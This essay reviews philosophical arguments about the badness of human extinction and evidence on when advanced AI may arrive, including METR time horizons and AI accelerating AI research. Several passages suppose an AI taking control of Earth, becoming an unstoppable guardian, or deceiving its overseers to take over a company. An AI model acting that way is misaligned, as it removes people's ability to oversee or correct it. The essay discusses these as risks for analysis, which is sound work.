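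One way to avoid the antinatalist conclusion is to hold that happy lives can compensate for miserable ones, but that no one has a reason to create happy lives for their own sake. A mostly happy future would then be acceptable, but no better than an empty one. This view keeps more of what people ordinarily believe about having children, but it requires giving up Parfit's claim.

The total view also counts miserable lives, so the value of survival depends on how good future lives would be. If the future contained more suffering than happiness, preventing extinction would make things worse. Ord responds that people should still protect humanity's future while they find out whether it is likely to be good, since extinction would end the inquiry. But this argument supports survival only if people could act on what they found, so it doesn't apply to a future in which AI had already taken away that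 choice.

### Whether extinction wrongs anyone

In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns (2017) asks whether causing extinction would be wrong, rather than whether it would make the world worse. She considers four possible reasons it would be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from ever existing, end rational life and civilisation, cause living people pain or death, and traumatise them psychologically.

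Finneron-Burns judges these reasons by contractualism, a theory on which an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People can reject a principle because of what it would do to them, but not on behalf of civilisation or the universe. People who never exist cannot object. She therefore accepts only the reasons about pain, death and trauma.

If she is right, an AI developer who recklessly caused human extinction would commit an immense wrong against the 8 billion people who died. But if AI companions became so appealing that people gradually stopped having children, and nobody minded, humanity would die out without anyone being wronged. The total view treats these two cases as nearly equally bad, because almost all the loss comes from the future lives that both prevent.

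In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) question an assumption about merely possible people that Finneron-Burns shares with the philosopher Johann Frick. One could challenge it by arguing that life can benefit you even if it isn't better for you than never existing, a comparison that may make no sense because there would be no "you" to compare. If life can be a benefit in this way, possible people might have some claim to it. Critics can still ask who holds that claim if the person never exists.

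### Reasons that don't depend on counting lives

Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, observes that many people think extinction would be a catastrophic tragedy but agree less about exactly why. Ord gives several reasons that don't involve adding up future lives.

One argument for preventing extinction concerns the past. Nobody alive today invented writing, nobody abolished smallpox alone, and projects such as understanding the universe take far longer than a lifetime. *Ethics of existential risk* explains that Ord draws on the eighteenth-century politician Edmund Burke, who described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and the unborn. A generation that let humanity die out would fail in a duty to everyone who came before it and lose any chance to make amends for past injustices.

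The dead didn't all want the same things, and some of their projects, such as empires, deserved to fail. A duty to them might also require less than Ord wants. If your grandparents built a business, you may owe them an effort to run it well but not a promise to keep it going forever.

Ord also treats humanity as a group that can have virtues and vices. A person who risks their whole future for a small immediate gain is imprudent, and he thinks a civilisation that neglects existential risk is too. He compares humanity to an adolescent whose power has outgrown their self-control. But neglecting a risk is a vice only if the risk is worth avoiding, so this argument is more persuasive to people who already think extinction is bad.

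Another reason extinction would matter is that humanity may be the only intelligent life in the universe. If so, nobody would be left to understand the universe or to protect other living things from natural disasters. If intelligent life is valuable for other reasons, its rarity determines how much of it would disappear with humanity, just as losing a great artist's last surviving painting is worse than losing one of a thousand. Rarity alone does not make something valuable, since even an ordinary pebble has a unique shape.

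These arguments give people who reject the total view some reason to care about extinction, but don't establish how strong that reason is. Only arguments about the number of future lives yield the enormous figures that are supposed to make existential risk more important than poverty or disease.

### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count in full. He argues that even then, people who think existential risk is high should usually place less value on reducing it. His starting point is a simple model, which he takes from Ord. Each century of human life has the same value, v, and each carries the same risk of extinction, r. Humanity has a chance of 1 − r of surviving this century, (1 − r)² of surviving the next one too, and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

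v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If the risk is 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries of human life, compared with 999 centuries if the risk is 0.1%.

Suppose every century carries the same existential risk r and is worth v if humanity survives it. Someone reduces this century's risk by a fraction f without changing the risk in later centuries, so the chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Survival is worth v for this century plus an expected v(1 − r)/r for all later ones, or v/r in total. The gain is therefore fr × v/r = fv. The r's cancel because a higher risk makes the reduction larger but the expected future shorter. Halving this century's risk is worth half as much as a century of human life, whether the risk is 20% or 2%.

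In this model, even removing all of this century's risk is worth no more than v. That is still a great deal, because with 8 billion people alive, a century contains 800 billion years of life. Cutting the risk by a tenth is worth 80 billion of those years, or ten for each person. So Thorstad's argument is compatible with the claim that extinction would be very important, but it counts against the claim that minute reductions in risk are worth almost any sacrifice. Suppose the risk is 20% and someone cuts it by a trillionth of its present level. That cut is worth 2,000 lives on Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ lives, but less than ten months of one person's life in Thorstad's model.

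More optimistic assumptions help less than one might expect. Thorstad considers cases where the value of each century grows linearly or quadratically with the number of centuries that have passed. At 20% risk per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.5v with linear growth and 4.5v with quadratic growth. At 0.2% risk, it is worth 50v and 49,950v. If value does not grow but the action cuts the risk by a tenth in every century forever, the action is worth only five-ninths of a century at 20% risk.

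The result changes completely if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk stays at r for N centuries and then falls permanently to a lower level, s. The gain from cutting this century's risk by f is then

fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − s)/s

The part before the plus sign is the gain during the dangerous period, which is never more than v. The rest is the gain from a better chance of reaching safety. With r at 20%, f at 10%, s at 0.01% and only one dangerous century, the gain is 0.02v + 199.98v, or 200v. That is 2,000 times the gain if the risk stays at 20%. The table gives the gain for other cases. Thorstad reports the values for two or more centuries, and the one-century values follow from his formula.

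| Length of dangerous period | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2v | 20v | 200v |
| 2 centuries | 1.6v | 16v | 160v |
| 5 centuries | 0.9v | 8.3v | 82v |
| 10 centuries | 0.4v | 2.8v | 26.9v |
| 20 centuries | 0.1v | 0.4v | 3v |
| 50 centuries | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |

Thorstad compares humanity to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend, it is worth spending a lot to survive. If it lasts for a year, survival is practically impossible, and the person would do better to enjoy the time they have. At 20% risk per century, humanity's chance of surviving 50 centuries is about 1 in 70,000, so making this century slightly safer hardly matters.

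Even the 200v figure assumes a remarkably low risk. At a risk of 0.01% per century, humanity would last a million years on average, about as long as a typical mammal species. To last an average of a billion years, as in Bostrom's calculation, the risk would have to fall to about 1 in 10 million per century. Thorstad (2024) argues in a later paper, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, that correcting three common mistakes brings the value of reducing existential risk far below the leading estimates.

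### Whether the danger will end

The astronomer Carl Sagan called the present a "time of perils", when humanity's power has grown faster than its wisdom. Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser, for example by becoming more patient and united. Thorstad replies that nobody has explained how this would reduce the risk by enough. A country with 5% of the world's population already has reason to protect that 5%, so a united world would have at most 20 times as much reason to act, while the required fall in risk, from 20% to 0.01%, is 2,000-fold. The comparison isn't exact, because a modest increase in motivation can sometimes solve a problem entirely, as when countries cooperated to eradicate smallpox. But Ord would need to show that existential risks can be solved in the same way.

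In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, consumption creates risk and spending on safety reduces it. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, so they should shift resources towards safety until the risk approaches zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments available. His main objection is that the risks that worry people most, including AI, come from new technology rather than from consumption. More safety research may not help either, since it can create new dangers, as when a machine that can deflect asteroids away from the Earth is used to send one towards it. Aschenbrenner's result also assumes that societies spend optimally, although each country would prefer others to pay for protection that benefits everyone.

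Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes. But Ord puts the existential risk from natural causes over the next century at about 1 in 10,000, a tiny part of the total risk he estimates. Thorstad doubts that an AI system able to take control of the Earth would be "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists".

Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI itself will end the danger. In 2014, Bostrom suggested that AI might put civilisation under the control of a single entity capable of managing existential risks. Such a system might detect an engineered virus before it spread, or stop anyone from building a hostile rival. Most of the danger would then fall in the period when people first built AI more capable than themselves. People might only have to build a reliable system of this kind once, whereas nuclear weapons remain a danger even after a century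 without nuclear war.

To keep the risk at 0.01% per century, however, the guardian and all its replacements would have to avoid disaster for a million years on average. An entity that could stop every dangerous project on Earth might also be one that nobody could stop, which would make it prepotent in Critch and Krueger's sense. If a small group controlled it, the time of perils could end in a permanent dictatorship. If nobody built a guardian, AI could prolong the danger, because each new generation of systems could bring a fatal mistake.

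So we can't be sure that the danger will be short, but the case for reducing it doesn't require certainty. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give either a very high or a very low probability to humanity's surviving for a billion years. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that the risk will fall from 20% to 0.01% after this century, and a 90% chance that it will stay at 20% forever. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 10% of 200v plus 90% of 0.1v, or about 20v. Even if the chance of reaching safety is only 1%, the gain is about 2v, 20 times the gain in the simple model.

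The same reply applies this reasoning to estimates of the risk. The economist Nicholas Stern used an annual extinction risk of 0.1%, which Yew-Kwang Ng suggests is at least ten times too high. If the risk is constant, humanity lasts for an average of about 1,000 years on Stern's figure and 10,000 on Ng's. Someone who finds the two figures equally credible should expect 5,500 years, not the 1,800 or so implied by averaging the risks. Uncertainty therefore favours the more optimistic estimate, but only because most of the value lies in scenarios where humanity survives for a long time.

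### Tiny probabilities of vast value

This way of reasoning can let tiny probabilities of vast gains override everything else. Philosophers call decision rules that do this fanatical. Suppose a stranger asks you for $10 and promises to use secret powers to create 10³⁰ happy lives. You think there is only a 1 in 10²⁰ chance that he is telling the truth. The expected benefit is still 10 billion lives, so a person who maximised expected value, and counted every new life in full, would pay him.

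Some critics think arguments about existential risk have the same fault. In the Cold Takes dialogue, one speaker compares preventing up to 10,000 untimely deaths with reducing the risk of extinction by "1% of 1% of 1% of 1%", or 1 in 100 million. If 10¹⁶ people could exist in the future, the reduction would help about 100 million of them on average, so it seems much better than preventing the deaths. But it would almost certainly help nobody, whereas the 10,000 people would live.

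Ignoring any probability below some threshold, such as 1 in a million, is a simple way to avoid fanaticism, but it overlooks how tiny contributions can add up. If a million donors each lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 100 million, together they lower it by a full percentage point. If each ignored their own contribution because it was below the threshold, none of them would give. Parfit argued that ignoring the small effects of one's own acts is a serious mistake because many such effects can together be large, as with pollution and overfishing.

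Another approach puts an upper limit on how good an outcome can be, so that 10³⁰ lives aren't much better than 10¹⁶. But the limit has to be set somewhere, and it seems arbitrary that a happy life should count for less because billions of others are happy elsewhere. Parfit also objected to a similar limit on the value of having more people. Its supporters didn't put the same limit on the badness of suffering, so a future with an enormous number of happy people and a much smaller number in agony could count as terrible.

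People can also reject maximising expected value and be averse to risk, giving more weight to the worst outcomes. If extinction is the worst outcome, a risk-averse person will try harder to avoid it. But if the worst outcome is a future full of suffering, risk aversion may count against survival.

The objection applies to AI only if the probabilities are tiny. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century and a national safety programme would reduce it by a tenth. The programme would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving humanity, and people routinely insure their homes against less likely disasters. One researcher might reduce the risk by only 1 in 10 million. That is close to an American's chance of dying on a ten-mile drive, and most drivers still wear a seat belt. But wearing a seat belt takes almost no effort, while the researcher may have to devote a whole career to the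 work.

The objection is much stronger against someone who admits that the chance of an AI catastrophe is only 1 in a trillion. Multiplying that chance by 10¹⁶ lives gives an expected loss of 10,000 lives, but nobody can tell a probability of 1 in a trillion from 1 in a quadrillion, and the lower probability would give an expected loss of only 10 lives. The size of the future can't make up for a lack of evidence that the danger is real. The objection is also strong against anyone who relies on the largest estimates of future lives, because those estimates require humanity to survive and also to settle the stars or live inside computers.

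### Replacement by conscious, flourishing AI

All these arguments become harder to apply if AI systems take humanity's place and live well. Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, traces the idea that this could be desirable to the AI researchers Hans Moravec in 1988 and Marvin Minsky in 1994. How the arguments apply depends partly on whether "humanity" means the biological species or, as Bostrom and Ord use the word, something broader. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, notes that philosophers writing about extinction use the word in many ways.

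Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues that humanity should choose to be replaced. He assumes that people will be able to create artificial minds with any morally relevant human feature, including consciousness, but without ageing, cruelty or irrational desires. His other premise is that we shouldn't make future generations much worse off for a small benefit to ourselves, even if our choice changes who those generations are. Most people who worry about climate change believe something like this. Shiller sees no good reason to accept this but deny that we should make future generations much better off when it takes only a small sacrifice from us. He concludes that if artificial beings would have far better lives than our children, using the same land and energy, we should create them instead.

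Shiller's argument doesn't depend on the total view, because he compares different groups who might live in the future and doesn't need to claim that more people are better. He also rules out force and suicide. Humanity would shrink gradually as people had fewer children, and the last generation would have artificial companions. He allows that a small number of humans might remain for the sake of diversity.

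Shiller considers the objection that human imperfections give life its depth. He replies that designers could include whatever imperfections make a life better, and that humans are unlikely to have exactly the right amount of misery by chance. He also argues for replacing humans rather than improving them, because designing a good mind from scratch is probably easier than repairing one that evolved, and because human bodies would still need far more food and space.

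Shiller's weakest condition is that living people must lose comparatively little. Many people want children and grandchildren more than almost anything else, and hope that their languages and religions will continue. They would lose a great deal if all of this ended, even if nobody forced them to accept it. Shiller thinks that attachment to our own species may be a bias like racism. But a parent who prefers their own child to a cleverer, happier stranger isn't prejudiced against the stranger. Mogensen's survey discusses a conservative view in ethics, which in its usual form holds that people have reason to keep valuable things that already exist, even if they could replace them with something better. On this view, humanity's value isn't only the welfare it contains, so people have reason to preserve it even if a replacement would contain more.

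AI that took control against people's wishes would be worse than anything Shiller defends, because it would kill billions of people or take away their future. The killing would be wrong under both Finneron-Burns's contractualism and an equivalence view of extinction, however happy the machines were afterwards. Their happiness could compensate only on views that count creating good lives as a benefit. On the total view, it could outweigh 8 billion deaths many times over. Someone who finds that monstrous can still accept that good AI lives have value, as long as they deny that creating new lives makes up for killing existing people.

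Even people who would welcome such successors can't be sure of getting them. Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça suggest preparing artificial successors in case a disaster such as an incurable virus dooms humanity. In a commentary on their proposal, Erler warns that planning for successors might make people too quick to accept extinction as inevitable, and asks what the successors' future would be worth if they weren't conscious. A machine might talk convincingly about joy but feel nothing, and once humans were gone, there might be no conscious being left to discover the mistake.

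This makes haste hard to justify, even on the total view. A billion years is 10 million centuries, so a century of research into whether AI systems are conscious would take only a ten-millionth of the time available. The delay would be worthwhile if there were more than about a 1 in 10 million chance both that the successors would feel nothing and that the research would reveal it. If humanity had a 1% chance of dying out from another cause during that century, leaving no successors, the chance of both would have to be more than about 1%.

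## When sufficiently capable AI could exist

An AI catastrophe is plausible in the 74 years left this century even if advanced AI doesn't arrive soon. A catastrophe would probably come some time after the technology, because people would first have to use powerful systems widely and lose the ability to stop them. If that took 30 years, advanced AI would have to exist by 2070. People who expect it in 2028 will disagree with people who expect it in 2060 about what governments should do this decade, but both dates leave enough time for a catastrophe before 2100.

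In 2020, Critch and Krueger cited as evidence a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of researchers who had published at a leading machine-learning conference. Respondents were asked when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The average forecast was a 10% chance within nine years (by 2025) and a 50% chance within 45 (by 2061). Respondents from Asia expected such machines in 30 years, and those from North America in 74. No such machines existed by the end of 2025, an outcome the average forecast had implied was 90% likely. AI could also be dangerous before it outperformed people at every task, including nursing and plumbing.

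### Ways of forecasting AI

Surveys draw on experts' judgement, which can include factors that nobody knows how to measure. But people who are good at building AI may not be good at predicting its progress, and differences in what respondents knew don't easily explain the gap between Asian and North American answers.

Forecasters can also compare computers with the brain. Carlsmith thought that 10¹⁵ operations per second would probably be enough to match a human brain. A brain working at that rate for 30 years would perform about 10²⁴ operations, so training a machine to an expert's level might take about as many. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 20 times as many to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023, and GPT-4 was far from an expert at most things. Perhaps machines learn less efficiently than children, or perhaps the estimate should include the evolution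 that shaped the child's brain, which would raise it enormously. The comparison suggests roughly when computers will be powerful enough, but not when the necessary software will be developed.

Economists model AI progress as the output of labour, computing power and data, and estimate how much further progress more of each would produce. They can use these models to study what happens when AI starts to supply the labour, but the models depend on figures that AI companies mostly keep private.

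The simplest forecasting method is to extend a measured trend, assuming that whatever drove it will continue. This requires a scale that covers both a system that can barely write a paragraph and one that can write a complicated program.

### METR's time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit organisation in Berkeley, California, uses human working time as its scale. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) sets out the method:

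1. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, whose results a computer can check.
2. People with relevant expertise do the tasks, and METR records how long they take.
3. An AI model attempts the same tasks, and METR records how often it succeeds.
4. METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

That length is the model's 50% time horizon. It measures how long the task takes a person, not how long the model works. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes the shortest tasks as 66 single steps that each take a software developer 1 to 30 seconds. *The latest AI scaling graph*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, describes one of the longest, in which the programmer has to match payments across currencies and time zones. It took experts nearly 24 hours.

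The curve has the form

P(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where P(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and β is 1, the model completes half of 16-hour tasks and 80% of four-hour tasks. It reaches 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes.

The first five figures below come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The last comes from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page METR updates as it tests new systems. OpenAI makes the GPT models and o1, and Anthropic makes the Claude models.

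| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The horizon's growth rate depends on which years one counts. METR originally found that the horizon doubled about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses more tasks, gives a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. METR later corrected its modelling, which lowered recent values by up to 20%. More recent estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months.

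Seven doublings would take the horizon from 16 hours to about 2,000 hours, roughly a person's working year. Starting from early 2026, that would happen in late 2027 if each doubling takes 89 days, in mid-2028 if it takes four months, and in spring 2030 if it takes seven months. The doubling time matters a great deal to anyone planning for the next few years, but much less to whether the horizon reaches a working year this century. Even if each doubling took five years, it would get there in about 2061.

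These dates assume that the latest measurements are right, but METR itself doesn't trust its longest ones. METR can locate a model's horizon only if some tasks are too hard for the model, and most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest, so its estimated horizon of 12 hours has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled every 5.6 months if the true figure is 5 hours, or every 3.5 months if it is 66. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with this set of tasks, so "at least 16 hours" partly reflects the limits of the test.

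A straight line on METR's chart also doesn't mean that AI's ability grows steadily. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones are hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that every measure of AI ability has this problem, because none has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. This is a good reason to distrust precise dates, but not to doubt that AI now completes many tasks it failed two years ago.

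### From tests to real work

Marcus objects that succeeding half the time is a low standard. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a response to the Mythos result, he points out that METR's chart covers only software and doesn't show whether AI can do the same work reliably. How much reliability matters depends on how much damage a failure does and whether the AI can try again. An employee who failed at half their tasks would soon be fired, but a hacker with the same failure rate might do very well.

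METR's tasks also leave out much of what makes work difficult. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences from real work that METR acknowledges. The tasks involve no other people or AI systems to work with or compete against, they rarely limit resources, and few of them penalize mistakes. An AI system trying to deceive its overseers or take over a company would face all of these difficulties. Witkin adds that METR timed too few people and chose them in a biased way.

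METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented the results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that required judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success. This works best where a computer can quickly check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, but nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice.

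In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the tests with work inside AI companies. OpenAI and Google have published how often their models succeed at real tasks of various lengths. Naam calculates that OpenAI's models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes, after adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and that Google's models do so on tasks of about 9 minutes. Extrapolating from test scores would give task lengths 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

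A 41-fold gap is less than five and a half doublings, so if each doubling takes four months, performance on real work would match today's test results within two years. Naam replies that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. His data are biased because staff choose which tasks to give to AI. If they hand over harder tasks as the models improve, the success rate on tasks of a given length may barely rise even though the models are doing much more. Still, his figures come from actual work, and they are strong evidence against treating a 16-hour horizon as the ability to replace an employee for two days.

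### AI's contribution to AI research

AI is learning to do AI research, so progress in AI could speed itself up. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), collects the evidence. Its more than 20 contributors include Hinton, Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The paper reports that AI wrote a few per cent of the code Anthropic approved in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. An automated system has also produced ideas, run experiments and written a paper that passed peer review at a workshop.

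These figures come mostly from the companies, and a company can write more code without making more progress. METR tried a more direct test with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR estimated that people spend about 16 hours, or $2,500, to make the training 1% faster. It then let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per attempt on an entry that people had already improved many times. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%. AI made progress more cheaply than people only on budgets below a threshold, which ranged from $0 to $3,300 depending on the model.

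Evidence from inside a leading company points to a larger effect. Between August and October 2026, METR's staff examined Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed its researchers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but was very uncertain about that share. Faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted.

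The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that staff with access to the best internal model believed it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. Both figures could still be right. If tasks that used to fill 55% of researchers' time became 12 times as fast with AI, and the rest took as long as before, research as a whole would go only twice as fast.

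Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that publishing the evidence might have shown competitors how to go faster. He also says METR concluded that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training models. Naam suggests that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. METR warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. The report is good evidence that AI now speeds up AI research noticeably, but much weaker evidence for the factor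 of two.

### Whether the gains compound

I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines, but this depends on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that design ability grows at least in proportion to intelligence. Many researchers have recently tried to measure whether it does. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people and many AI systems could sustain an intelligence explosion together, without a single program that rewrites itself. But the fact that AI does a growing share of research doesn't prove that an explosion is under way.

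Thorstad, who also questioned the value of reducing existential risk, doubts that the gains compound for long, because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. He cites a finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that it took 18 times as many researchers to keep chips improving at their usual rate in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. He also argues that a single slow step can hold up the whole process, and that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in ability, as in chess. He thinks predictions of such extraordinary growth need correspondingly strong evidence.

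His argument is stronger against an intelligence explosion than against advanced AI. Chess programs improved at a steady rate and still beat the world champion in 1997.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turn the dispute into a condition that researchers could test. Let A be the efficiency of AI algorithms, Ȧ the speed at which people and machines improve them, and C the capability of the resulting AI. Write ε(Y, X) for the percentage change in Y when X rises by 1%. Progress keeps accelerating, without any more people or computing power, if

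ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

The first term is the effect of past discoveries on new ones, which is well below 1 in most industries because ideas get harder to find. The product is the feedback through AI, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Suppose the first term is 0.3 and the product is 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4. The total is 0.7, so progress slows unless someone adds researchers or chips. If AI becomes twice as useful to researchers, the product rises to 0.8 and the total to 1.1, so progress keeps accelerating even without more researchers or chips.

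Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI has not reached this point yet. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. A one-point increase would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive, but their rough calculation, based on reports from engineers, suggests a gain of about 9%. They think the gain is growing. They completed the calculation in September 2026, before METR's report on Anthropic. Even a year of doubled progress wouldn't settle the question, though, because better tools that gave researchers a single large boost would look much the same for the first year.

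Chan and colleagues consider what would happen after AI had taken over all AI research. The result depends on r, the returns to research effort, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If r is above 1, the workforce of AI researchers grows faster than ideas become harder to find. Estimates for three areas of AI research put r between 1.2 and 1.9. The table uses a simple model in which the AI workforce grows in proportion to software efficiency, nothing else limits its growth and the first doubling takes a year.

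| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 25 years |
| 1 | the same | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 6.3 years |
| 1.9 | 28% shorter | 3.4 years |

Chan and colleagues calculate that with r in this range, progress would become ten times as fast within about 18 months. In the simple model, that happens only if the first doubling takes between about two and six months. The speed of an explosion therefore depends heavily on its initial pace, as well as on r.

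Computing power might also hold back an intelligence explosion. Researchers have to test their ideas on hardware, so a million AI researchers with no more chips than before might spend most of their time waiting. The limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest models grow, but nobody knows whether they do. Training a leading model can also take three months or more, however clever its designers are. Chan and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary and sometimes indirect, and conclude only that it is consistent with an explosion.

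An intelligence explosion might also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the ability to improve algorithms from the broader abilities that matter in the economy, and the first could improve much faster than the second. The risk of catastrophe would depend largely on whether skills such as hacking, persuasion and biology improved along with the algorithms.

Advanced AI could exist this century even without an intelligence explosion. An explosion would shorten the warning time, so a government that expected ten years to prepare might have only one year.

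### Reasons to expect slower progress

Recent gains may depend on a one-time shift of computing power to reinforcement learning. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post, estimates that time horizons are now growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. A company that devotes 1% of its computing power to reinforcement learning can increase this tenfold by diverting another 9% from other uses. Once the share is 50%, the next tenfold increase requires more than five times as much computing power in total. Ord makes a similar argument and expects "appreciable slowing" from 2027. He adds that letting a model think for longer also improves its answers, but that the company has to pay for this every time someone uses the model.

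Data may run short as well. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. Models can produce their own training data in coding and mathematics and check the results, but in biology someone has to run an experiment, which is slow and often inconclusive.

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who helped pioneer today's methods, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He thinks a system that learns mainly from text doesn't acquire a young child's understanding of the physical world, and can't plan properly without it. He expects progress to come from systems that learn to predict what will happen in the world, and is trying to build them. If he is right, forecasts based on language models predict dates that are too early, but his own project might still produce human-level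 AI well before 2070.

Marcus credits much of the recent improvement to conventional software that companies have built around the models, such as tools that run code and check it. He sees this as support for his long-standing view that neural networks need to be combined with explicit rules. But people would use the combined system, so it doesn't matter much for judging its danger which part deserves the credit.

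### Fast and slow forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, is known for some of the earliest dates, which have moved back and forth. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, placed an intelligence explosion in 2027. By then its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already moved his median estimate to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) introduced a new model that put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's dates slightly earlier. In November 2026 the group published another update, which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists under the title "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

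METR's report on Anthropic may explain part of the latest change. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI can, by mid-2028, complete research projects that take people months.

As of July 2026, about 1,900 people had used Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, to predict when the "first general AI system" would arrive. Their combined estimate was October 2032. The combined estimate for a "weakly general" system, which has to pass an easier set of tests, was August 2028.

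The Forecasting Research Institute got much later dates from the panel of experts it surveyed in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, and superforecasters gave 2047. The experts' figures together imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

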